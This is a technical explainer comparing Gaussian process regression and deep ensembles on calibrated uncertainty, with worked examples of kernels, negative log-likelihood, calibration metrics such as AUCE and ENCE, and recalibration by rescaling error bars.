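# Deep ensembles and Gaussian process regression: which gives better-calibrated uncertainty, and how recalibration changes the answer

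## What are the two methods, and what is a calibrated error bar?

Gaussian process regression and deep ensembles both predict a number from one or more inputs, a task called regression. With each prediction they return an error bar, an estimate of how far the prediction may be from the truth. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions, and its error bar follows from that distribution by algebra. A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks trained separately on the same data. Its error bar comes partly from the uncertainty each network outputs and partly from how much the networks' predictions differ.

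A typical use for either method is to replace a slow computer simulation with a fast approximation, which engineers call a surrogate. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, trace the practice of fitting GPs to slow design simulations back to the early 2000s. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, describes how a surrogate reduces a policy search in economics to a small optimisation problem. Without one, the search would require fully solving an economic model thousands of times.

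Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, built surrogates for a program that computes the aerodynamics of a missile. The inputs were five flight conditions, including speed and angle of attack, and the outputs were six force and moment coefficients. They ran the program 9,800 times and trained on 80% of the runs. A designer can use such a surrogate to predict the coefficients almost instantly for a condition that nobody has simulated, but must then decide whether to trust the prediction or run the program again. An error bar helps with that decision if its width reflects how far off the prediction is likely to be.

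For an input $x$, both methods return a predictive mean $\mu(x)$, which is the prediction itself, and a predictive variance $\sigma^2(x)$, which sets the error bar. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and if the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations is a 95% interval. Nemani and colleagues give the example of a bearing with a predicted remaining life of 120 ± 15 weeks at 95%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of a little under 8 weeks.

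### A Gaussian process, from the kernel up

In a GP model the value of the unknown function $f$ at every input is a random quantity. The definition in Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, is short: any finite number of these values have a joint Gaussian distribution. To write such a distribution down one needs a mean for each value, which practitioners usually set to zero, and a covariance for each pair of values. The kernel supplies the covariances. The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

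$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

At zero distance the kernel equals the output scale $\sigma_f^2$, the variance of the function value at any input before any data are observed. The covariance between function values at two inputs falls towards zero as the inputs move apart, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how fast. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares the function values at $x=5$ and $x=10$, which are essentially uncorrelated when the length scale is 0.1 but highly correlated when it is 10 (the formula gives 0.88).

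Data enter by conditioning. Rasmussen and Williams suggest picturing a large supply of random functions from which one throws away all those that disagree with the observations. The functions that survive have a mean and a variance at each input, and because everything is Gaussian, a formula gives both without any drawing or discarding. Suppose each observation is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma_n^2$. Write $K$ for the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ for the list of kernel values between the new input $x_*$ and each training input, $I$ for the identity matrix and $\mathbf{y}$ for the observed outputs. Then

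$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the variance $v$ as the prior variance reduced by the information in the observations. Because $v$ measures uncertainty in the underlying function, an error bar on a new noisy observation must also include the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$.

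With a single training point, the matrices reduce to single numbers. For example, suppose $\ell = 1$, $\sigma_f^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 0.1$, and the one observation is an output of 2 at input 0. The kernel value between input 0 and the new input 1 is $e^{-1/2} = 0.607$. The predicted mean is $0.607 \times 2 / 1.1 = 1.10$, and the variance is $1 - 0.607^2/1.1 = 0.67$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.82. At input 3 the kernel value is only 0.011, so the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation returns to 1.00, almost as if there were no data. Garnett (2023), in the chapter *Gaussian Processes* of a book on Bayesian optimisation, notes that a single observation shrinks the standard deviation by a factor $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the observation and the value to predict.

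The same example shows what each kernel setting does. In every row below, the only observation is the output of 2 at input 0, and the prediction is for input 1.

| Settings | Mean | Standard deviation of the function | Standard deviation of a new observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell=1$, $\sigma_f^2=1$, $\sigma_n^2=0.1$ | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Length scale 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Length scale 3 | 1.72 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
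| Output scale 4 | 1.18 | 1.60 | 1.63 |
| Noise variance 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Output scale 4 and noise variance 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.63 | 1.75 |

A long length scale keeps the error bars narrow over a wide range around an observation, while a short one lets them widen almost at once. A larger noise variance gives the observation less weight, so the mean moves back towards zero. The last row multiplies both the output scale and the noise variance by 4, which leaves the prediction unchanged and exactly doubles the standard deviations. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) uses the noise-free version of this fact, in which multiplying the kernel by a constant rescales the variance without changing the mean.

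The settings also trade off against each other. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at wrong values and fitted the other two settings. At a length scale of 0.3, the fitted noise dropped to 0.00005 because the function could follow every wiggle in the data. It rose to 0.89 at a length scale of 3, where most of the real variation was counted as noise.

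Suppose we add a second observation to the hand-worked example, an output of 1 at input 2, and predict at input 1 again with the original settings. Both training points are one unit away, so they get the same weight, 0.491. The mean becomes $0.491 \times (2+1) = 1.47$, and the variance falls from 0.67 to 0.40. If we change the second output from 1 to −2, the mean drops to zero but the variance is still 0.40, so the error bar is the same whether the two outputs are similar or opposite.

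The formula for $v$ does not contain $\mathbf{y}$, so for fixed kernel settings the variance depends on where the data lie and not on the observed values, as *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) also notes. Far from all the data, the variance returns to the output scale whatever the observed values are, so a GP with sensible settings gives wide error bars there by construction. But if the function is rougher or smoother than the kernel implies, the error bars do not adjust, and they can shrink faster or slower than the actual error as data accumulate. Naslidnyk and colleagues work on this problem. The observed values affect the error bars only indirectly, when the practitioner uses them to choose the kernel settings, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood (the density that the GP gives to all the training outputs together).

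### A deep ensemble, step by step

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the standard method for building deep ensembles. It needs no kernel and very little change to ordinary neural network training.

1. Build $M$ networks of identical design, the members, and give each one its own random starting weights. Their recommended default is $M=5$.
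2. Give each network two outputs: a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. The second output is the variance head. A smooth function keeps it positive, and a tiny minimum value keeps the arithmetic stable.
3. Train each member on the whole training set, in small batches and in its own shuffled order, to minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a loss that takes in both outputs.
4. At a new input, collect the $M$ means and $M$ variances and combine them into one Gaussian.

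Older ensemble methods often give each member a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their results worse; a resample contains on average only 63% of the distinct training points, and networks do better with more data. Random starting weights and shuffling gave enough variety. Nemani and colleagues explain that training searches a space with many local optima, and different starting points lead to different ones. The members fit the training data about equally well, but their predictions can differ a lot elsewhere.

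The combined mean is the plain average of the members' means, and the combined variance has two parts:

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m(x)$$

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2(x) + \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m^2(x) - \mu_*^2(x)\right)$$

The first part is the average of the members' predicted variances. The part in brackets, the spread, is the variance of their predicted means. If five members predict means of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, with an average variance of 0.04, the combined mean is 1.1, the spread is 0.02, and the total variance is 0.06, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. If at another input they predict means of 0.2, 2.1, −0.5, 1.4 and 2.3 with the same variances, the combined mean is still 1.1, but the spread rises to 1.18 and the standard deviation to 1.10.

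Every term in this formula depends on the observed outputs, unlike the GP variance, because the members fit their means and variances to those outputs. The formula doesn't guarantee that the error bars widen away from the data, but they do widen if the members disagree there, which they often do.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

The first part of the ensemble variance, the average stated variance, is meant to capture aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty, the noise in the data that would remain however much data one collected. The second part, the spread, is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, the lack of knowledge that more data would reduce. In a GP, the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty and $v(x_*)$ epistemic uncertainty. A basic GP has a single noise variance for all inputs, while a variance head can predict more noise in one region than in another.

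The separation is less clean than the formula suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that such splits are a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as noise or as ignorance depending on the type of model and its inputs. Suppose the output depends on two inputs and the model receives only one. The variance head's noise estimate will then include the effect of the missing input, even though adding that input could remove it. The missile surrogate models a deterministic simulation, which always returns the same answer for the same input, so there is no measurement noise. The variance head must still output a positive value, which mostly reflects the network's own misfit.

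Some ensembles have no variance head. Their members output only a mean and train on squared error, so the spread of their predictions is the entire error bar. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called this a common heuristic and tested it against their recipe on 20 points from a cubic curve with a noise standard deviation of 3. Learning the variance gave visibly better error bars. Where noisy observations are plentiful, the members agree on the curve, so their spread is close to zero, but new observations still scatter around the curve by about 3. A paper's results for "an ensemble" therefore depend on which kind it used.

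### How the negative log-likelihood scores an error bar

The NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to what actually happened. For a Gaussian prediction it is

$$\text{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The first term grows with the width of the bar. The second is the squared error relative to that width, and it explodes when the bar is narrow and the error is not. A few values show the pull in each direction:

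| Stated standard deviation | NLL when the error is 0.1 | NLL when the error is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.88 | 198.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.23 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.11 |

For the small error, the wide bar's NLL is about 2.5 nats higher than the narrow bar's, while for the large error the narrow bar's NLL is nearly 200 nats higher than the wide bar's. The NLL thus penalizes both mistakes, but overconfidence much more heavily, so a few badly overconfident points can dominate an average. (The NLL can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) For any single point, the best standard deviation equals the size of the error. Nobody knows that size in advance, so the best a model can do over many similar points is to predict their root mean squared error. A variance head trained on the NLL can therefore learn to give large variances where errors are large and small ones where they are small, since this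 lowers the loss.

However, the NLL improves both when predictions get more accurate and when error bars fit the errors better, so you cannot tell from the NLL alone which happened.

### Calibrated is not the same as useful

A model is calibrated if its stated uncertainty matches the observed errors, so that its 90% intervals contain about 90% of new outcomes. Yang and Yee give an example with ten test points and a 60% interval. If six points fall inside, the interval is well calibrated. If only four do, the interval is too narrow and the model is overconfident; if eight do, the interval is too wide and the model is underconfident. Researchers usually summarize calibration with a single number such as AUCE, the average gap between nominal and observed coverage, or ENCE, the average relative gap between stated and actual error over bins of test points.

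A calibrated model can still be uninformative. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, showed this with simulated weather forecasters. Each day has a state $\mu$, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the day's outcome is drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster observes $\mu$ and forecasts the Gaussian that the outcome is drawn from. The "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and forecasts a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Over 10,000 simulated days, both passed the standard check of calibration. The climatological forecaster passed because the outcomes across all days do have variance 2, but its forecast contains no information about any particular day.

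Its 90% intervals are also wider, at 4.7 units compared with 3.3 for the ideal forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues call the concentration of a forecast its sharpness. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Their principle is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The ideal forecaster's expected NLL is lower by 0.35 nats per day. In the missile case, the climatological surrogate would return the average coefficient with the same wide error bar for every flight condition. Its coverage could be acceptable, but the designer couldn't use the error bars to decide where to run the program again.

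The opposite case matters more for comparing GPs with ensembles. Suppose two models make identical predictions, but one has correct Gaussian error bars and the other has bars exactly half as wide. The second model's 90% intervals contain only about 59% of outcomes, and its NLL is 0.81 nats per point worse. (Bars twice as wide as the correct ones would worsen the NLL by 0.32.) Yet both models rank the inputs from most to least certain in the same order, and doubling the second model's standard deviations fixes both its coverage and its NLL without changing any predictions. Yang and Yee rescale their ensembles' error bars in this way after training, using one factor for each output and leaving the network weights unchanged. A published ranking of GPs and deep ensembles may therefore reflect what the models learned about the function and their own errors, or only the scale of their error bars.

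## How is calibration measured, and can the measures disagree?

Researchers compare predicted uncertainty with actual errors on test points not used in training or recalibration to distinguish an error of scale from a failure to learn. They can count how often prediction intervals contain the outcome, compare the predicted standard deviations with the size of the errors, or average the negative log-likelihood (NLL). These measures can give conflicting results for the same model and data.

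### Interval coverage and AUCE

Coverage is the simplest measure. For a level $p$, such as 90%, build the central interval around each prediction and count the share of outcomes that fall inside. With Gaussian predictions and $n$ test points,

$$C(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{|y_i-\mu_i| \le z_p\,\sigma_i\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $z_p$ is the half-width of the interval in standard deviations (0.67 at 50%, 1.64 at 90%). AUCE, short for area under the calibration error curve, averages the gap between $C(p)$ and $p$ over $K$ levels:

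$$\text{AUCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |C(p_k) - p_k|$$

Yang and Yee use nine confidence levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. An AUCE of 0.05 means that coverage is off by five percentage points on average, but it doesn't show whether coverage is too high or too low. If the errors are Gaussian, error bars twice as wide as they should be give an AUCE of 0.23 and error bars half as wide as they should be give 0.22, so telling them apart requires the coverage curve.

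A more serious weakness is that coverage averages over all test points. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, constructed a case where coverage is perfect even though the width of every error bar is random. Every outcome $y$ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each prediction, the model ignores its input, draws its own random number $z$ from the same Gaussian, and predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on 0 with scale $|z|$. The 50% interval of a Cauchy distribution extends one scale either side of its centre, so it contains the outcome when $|y|<|z|$, which happens half of the time because $y$ and $z$ come from the same distribution. Coverage is also exact at the other levels, because the ratio of two independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard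 deviation 1 has a Cauchy distribution. AUCE is therefore zero with enough data.

Levi and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of 50,000 points, where the true noise varied with the input but the stated standard deviations were random numbers between 1 and 10. They applied the correction from *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018), which estimates from held-out data what share of outcomes falls below each stated quantile and relabels the quantiles to match. Afterwards, coverage was almost perfect at every level, but the stated standard deviations were still unrelated to the true ones.

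### ENCE

Levi and colleagues proposed ENCE, the expected normalized calibration error, to catch such cases. Its calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the test points by stated standard deviation and cut them into $B$ bins of equal size.
2. In each bin $b$, compute the root of the mean stated variance, $\text{RMV}_b$, and the root mean squared error, $\text{RMSE}_b$.
3. Average the relative gap over the bins:

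$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|\text{RMV}_b - \text{RMSE}_b|}{\text{RMV}_b}$$

If the error bars are random, the bins with large stated uncertainty have no larger errors than the others, and ENCE is high. But a model that gives the same standard deviation everywhere gets an ENCE of zero if that number matches its overall error. Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation of the stated standard deviations, which is zero for constant error bars. It doesn't replace ENCE, since random error bars vary a lot too. ENCE also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, because it divides by the stated standard deviation. Error bars twice as wide as they should be score 0.5, and error bars half as wide as they should be score 1.0. The score can't exceed 1 however wide the bars are, but it grows without limit as they get narrower.

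ENCE depends on the choice of bins. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, simulated 5,000 perfectly calibrated points and obtained an ENCE of 5% with 36 bins. Each bin's error fluctuates by chance, and because ENCE uses absolute values, these fluctuations add up instead of cancelling. For calibrated data, ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins, so comparing models requires identical binning. By the same reasoning, a perfect model with Gaussian errors would score about 8% with the missile study's 980 test points and 20 bins.

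Pernot's remedy is to compute ENCE for several bin counts, plot it against the square root of the count, and extrapolate the line to zero bins. For a calibrated model, the intercept should be compatible with zero. On 13,885 predicted molecular energies with a published ENCE of about 5%, the intercept was about 2%, which indicates a small but real miscalibration. A few very large errors had also inflated ENCE when there were few bins. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) adds that ENCE has no threshold for deciding whether a model is calibrated, and recommends at least 30 points per bin.

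The result also depends on how the test points are sorted. Yang and Yee sort theirs by the true output instead of the stated standard deviation. With noisy data, this can make a perfect model look miscalibrated, because extreme outcomes are partly the result of extreme noise. For example, Gneiting and colleagues' ideal weather forecaster correctly states a standard deviation of 1 every day, but its root mean squared error is 1.57 on days with an outcome near 2.8 and 0.71 on days with an outcome near 0. The distortion should be small for the missile surrogate, which has no measurement noise and makes errors that are small compared with the range of its outputs.

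### Held-out NLL

Held-out negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over the test points, does not require confidence levels or bins. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that predicting the true distribution gives the best expected score. When the noise varies between inputs, random and constant error bars both raise the NLL.

Accuracy can hide bad calibration in the negative log-likelihood (NLL). Suppose models A and B both predict errors with a standard deviation of 1, but the actual standard deviation is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. A is perfectly calibrated and B's error bars are twice as wide as they should be, yet B has the better NLL, 1.04 against 1.42. With correct error bars, B's NLL would be 0.73. The NLL also depends on units, so converting the outputs from metres to centimetres adds 4.6 nats per point for every model.

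*How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compares models of atomic energies and forces using a relative log-likelihood, because accuracy dominated the size of the NLL. A score of 0% corresponds to the NLL of a constant error bar equal to the model's test RMSE, and 100% to the NLL of an oracle whose error bar for each prediction equals the actual size of that error. This removes most of the effect of accuracy and units, but no real model can reach 100%, because nobody knows the size of an individual error in advance.

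### Two worked examples

In the first example, the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts a standard deviation of 2 everywhere. In the second, the model predicts 1 everywhere, but 90% of the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 10% have a standard deviation of 2.78. This mixture has heavy tails, with many small errors and a few very large ones. The values below are for a very large test set.

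| | Bars twice too wide | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 50% interval | 82% | 76% |
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 99.9% | 94% |
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 99.99% | 95% |
| Coverage of the 99% interval | nearly 100% | 96% |
| AUCE, levels 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| ENCE | 0.50 | 0 |
| Scale factor with the lowest NLL | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUCE after scaling | 0 | 0.17 |

Halving every standard deviation in the first example removes all of the miscalibration. In the second, scaling changes nothing, because the scale factor with the lowest NLL is already 1. That factor depends only on the average squared standardised error (the error divided by the stated standard deviation, then squared), which is 1 here. ENCE is zero for the same reason. The model's 50% intervals are still much too wide and its 99% intervals too narrow, but a paper that reported only ENCE and 95%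 coverage would not show this, because the 95% intervals happen to cover 95% of outcomes.

The quantile correction of Kuleshov and colleagues would fix the coverage by narrowing the 50% interval from ±0.67 to ±0.37 and widening the 99% interval from ±2.58 to ±4.57. The stated distribution has the wrong shape, which a single multiplier can't change.

The measures disagree in a similar way for Yang and Yee's GP on the missile data. Its predicted standard deviations match its errors fairly well bin by bin, but its intervals cover more outcomes than they should. Many small errors and a few large ones would produce this pattern.

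Suppose another model makes the same predictions in the second example but identifies the difficult 10% of points, giving them a standard deviation of 2.78 and the rest 0.5. ENCE is zero for both models, but this model's AUCE is also zero and its NLL is 0.52 nats per point lower. It scores 45% on the relative log-likelihood scale, compared with 0% for the constant bar. Because its standard deviations are exactly right, a model would need more information than each point's difficulty to gain any of the remaining 55%.

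### Ranking is a different question

The informed model's uncertainties also rank predictions by how much a user should distrust them, which the constant bar cannot do. Ranking measures test this ability. One is the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and the size of the error. Another is AUSE, the area under the sparsification error curve. To compute it, one removes test points in order of stated uncertainty, largest first, records how fast the average error of the remaining points falls, and compares that with removing the largest errors first.

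Both measures depend only on the order of the points, so recalibration with one scale factor can't change them, however much it improves calibration. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019) calls AUSE a relative measure and calibration an absolute one, and reports both. In the missile case, a ranking is enough to choose which condition to simulate next, but the designer needs the size of the error bar to decide whether a coefficient is accurate enough to use without a simulation.

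Even a model that knows every point's true standard deviation gets a modest ranking score, because errors are partly random. If one point has twice the true standard deviation of another and both errors are Gaussian, the first point has the larger error only 70% of the time.

### One name, several quantities

Published values are hard to compare because the names of the measures are not standard. "ECE", for expected calibration error, comes from classification, where it is the average gap between a classifier's predicted confidence and its share of correct answers. In regression, some authors use it for coverage gaps, either absolute or squared, and others for a comparison of uncertainty with error. For example, *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) compares the average predicted uncertainty in each bin with the average size of the error. For a single output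 with Gaussian errors, the average size of the error is 0.80 standard deviations, so correct standard deviations would not give an ECE of zero.

The name ENCE is no safer. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) computes it from variances instead of standard deviations. Coverage measures have many names too: *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) combines coverage at several levels into a "Coverage Calibration Error". The differences are large even for a single model. Here are some of the values for the example with bars twice too wide:

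| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| AUCE, central intervals at levels 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration error: sum of squared gaps, for one-sided quantiles at the same levels | 0.13 |
| Root mean square of those one-sided gaps | 0.12 |
| ENCE | 0.50 |
| Relative gap between variances | 0.75 |
| Absolute gap between mean variance and mean squared error (UCE, sometimes also called ECE) | 3, in squared output units |

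The sum of squared gaps also grows when one adds more levels, while an average does not.

### How far the measures agree in practice

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, trained five-member deep ensembles on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets and ranked the datasets by each of 13 measures. On the real data, NLL gave much the same order as plain RMSE. AUCE (which the paper calls ECPE) and Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration error formed a second group with similar rankings, which ENCE matched more loosely. Some correlations between the two groups were negative, and one dataset ranked among the best by NLL and among the worst by the coverage measures.

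That result is less alarming than it sounds because RMSE belongs to the same group as NLL. The group's order therefore mostly reflects how easy each dataset is to predict and the scale of its outputs, and there is no reason for calibration to follow that order. Their before-and-after test, which applied four recalibration methods to the ensembles for the real datasets, is more worrying. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one measure improved by more than 3% while another got worse by more than 3%.

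Wibbeke and colleagues also simulated perfectly calibrated predictions and then made them miscalibrated. When they shrank all the standard deviations by 10%, the coverage measures almost always worsened by more than 3%, but the NLL usually did not. Much of this difference comes from the 3% threshold. Shrinking correct Gaussian error bars by 10% raises the NLL by only 0.012 nats, less than 1% of its starting value of 1.42, while ENCE rises from near zero to 0.11. A percentage change in NLL means little because changing the units shifts the starting value.

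In their most realistic test, they distorted the means and standard deviations by up to 10% in either direction, by different amounts at different points. The coverage measures wrongly improved for about half of the datasets, which can happen because overconfidence at some points offsets underconfidence at others. NLL and ENCE detected the distortions far more reliably. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE, with at least 500 to 1,000 test points. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had earlier compared four measures on four synthetic datasets and preferred Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration error. Wibbeke and colleagues also advise reporting several measures, since an author who chooses one after seeing the results can often find one that improved.

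## Why are Gaussian processes trained on negative log-likelihood, and does that calibrate them?

Training a Gaussian process (GP) usually means choosing the kernel settings that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the same as minimising a negative log-likelihood (NLL). The members of a deep ensemble also train on an NLL, but they sum it over individual outputs, while a GP uses the joint NLL of all the training outputs. The joint NLL includes a kind of recalibration, which works well if the kernel suits the function being modelled but can fail badly if it doesn't.

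### Data fit and complexity

In the notation used so far, the log marginal likelihood of $n$ training outputs is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{y}^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(K+\sigma_n^2 I) - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, call the first two terms by their usual names, data fit and model complexity. The data-fit term is good when inputs that the kernel treats as similar have similar outputs. The complexity term depends only on the inputs and the settings. The determinant in this term is large for a kernel that allows many different patterns of outputs, such as one with a short length scale.

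The complexity term acts as a penalty because a probability density has to integrate to 1. A kernel that allows many patterns must spread its density over all of them, so it gives less to the pattern that occurred. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an automatic Occam's razor, a preference for the most constrained model that is consistent with the data.

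Two noise-free observations are enough to show the trade-off. With an output scale of 1, the only remaining setting is the kernel correlation between the two inputs, which rises with the length scale. For outputs of 1 and 0.5, the second and third columns show what each term adds to the NLL.

| Kernel correlation | Data fit | Complexity | NLL, outputs 1 and 0.5 | NLL, outputs 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
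| 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 2.46 | 2.84 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | −0.51 | 1.95 | 1.88 |
| 0.87 | 0.78 | −0.71 | 1.91 | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 6.53 | −1.96 | 6.41 | 0.38 |

For outputs of 1 and 0.5, the negative log-likelihood is lowest at a correlation of about 0.87. A weaker correlation puts more density on pairs of outputs that differ a lot, and a much stronger one makes a difference of 0.5 very implausible. The last column has no such minimum, which causes problems later.

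### Why squared error cannot choose the kernel

Many regression methods train on squared error, but a GP can't. Without noise, its mean at the training inputs is $KK^{-1}\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{y}$, so every kernel gives zero training error, whatever its length scale. If the noise variance is also free, minimizing squared error pushes that variance to zero.

Squared error on held-out points does better, because the length scale affects predictions between the training points. *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances* (Ginsbourger and Schärer, 2022) discusses methods that choose the length scale this way. But the output scale of a noise-free GP changes only the error bars, not the mean, so squared error can't determine it, even on held-out points. The NLL depends on both the mean and the error bars, so minimizing it can fit all the settings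 at once.

### The marginal likelihood as a sum of predictions

The chain rule of probability splits a joint density into a product of conditional ones. Put the training points in any order, and let $m_{i-1}(x_i)$ and $v_{i-1}(x_i)$ be the mean and variance that the GP predicts for output $i$ from the outputs before it (with the noise variance included in $v$). Then

$$-\log p(\mathbf{y}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(2\pi v_{i-1}(x_i)\big) + \frac{(y_i-m_{i-1}(x_i))^2}{2v_{i-1}(x_i)}\right]$$

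Each term is the NLL of a single Gaussian prediction. The data-fit term is therefore half the sum of the squared standardised errors, and the complexity term is half the sum of the log variances. With outputs of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, for example, the GP predicts 0 with variance 1 for the first output, so the squared standardised error is 1. It then predicts 0.8 with variance 0.36 for the second, which gives $0.3^2/0.36 = 0.25$. The two errors sum to 1.25, and half of that is the data-fit term of 0.63 in the table.

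So a GP predicts each output before using it, whereas a neural network's training loss scores predictions for points the network has already fitted. The GP's predictions aren't fully held out, because its kernel settings are fitted to all of the outputs, but there are usually only a few settings.

The total doesn't depend on the order of the points. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, used this to prove that the marginal likelihood is a form of cross-validation. Leave-$p$-out cross-validation holds out $p$ of the $n$ points, predicts each of them from the other $n-p$, and averages the log density over every possible choice of the $p$ points. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of these averages over all $p$ from 1 to $n$. With 20 training points there are more than a million possible held-out sets, and a single calculation of the log marginal likelihood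 accounts for all of them.

### A built-in recalibration step

The best output scale has a closed form. Compute $K$ with an output scale of 1 and no noise, and multiply it by an unknown $\sigma_f^2$. The parts of $-2\log p(\mathbf{y})$ that depend on $\sigma_f^2$ are

$$\frac{\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{\sigma_f^2} + n\log\sigma_f^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\sigma_f^2 = \frac{\mathbf{y}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-m_{i-1}(x_i))^2}{v_{i-1}(x_i)}$$

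The second form, which Naslidnyk and colleagues also give, is the average squared standardised error of the one-step-ahead predictions at an output scale of 1. Multiplying every variance by $\hat\sigma_f^2$ makes this average exactly 1. The same holds with noise if the noise variance is also free, because one can then multiply both variances by the same factor.

In ordinary recalibration, the scale factor with the lowest NLL also makes the average squared standardized error equal 1. The formula for $\hat\sigma_f^2$ is the same, except that it uses one-step-ahead errors on the training data instead of errors on a calibration set, and it gives the square of the scale factor because $\hat\sigma_f^2$ multiplies variances. In this sense, a GP trained by maximum likelihood has already had its error bars rescaled once. This gives some support to comparisons like Yang and Yee's, which recalibrated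 the ensembles but not the GP.

### Predictions from almost no data

The support is limited because the average covers predictions made from very different amounts of data, from none for the first prediction to all but one point for the last. On average, the predictions use about half of the training set. Fong and Holmes point out that 10% of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. A user makes every prediction with the full training set, so the error bars need to be right for that amount of data.

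If the kernel is correct, the squared standardised error has the same expected value at every stage, so early predictions are as informative about the scale as late ones. If the kernel is wrong, the squared standardised errors can average 1 even when the early error bars are too narrow and the late ones too wide, or the reverse.

Suppose two inputs have a kernel correlation of 0.8 and both outputs equal 1. With an output scale of 1, the GP predicts 0 for the first output with variance 1, so the squared standardised error is 1. After observing that output, it predicts 0.8 for the second with variance 0.36, so the squared standardised error is $0.2^2/0.36 = 0.111$. The maximum likelihood output scale is the average of these two squared errors, 0.556.

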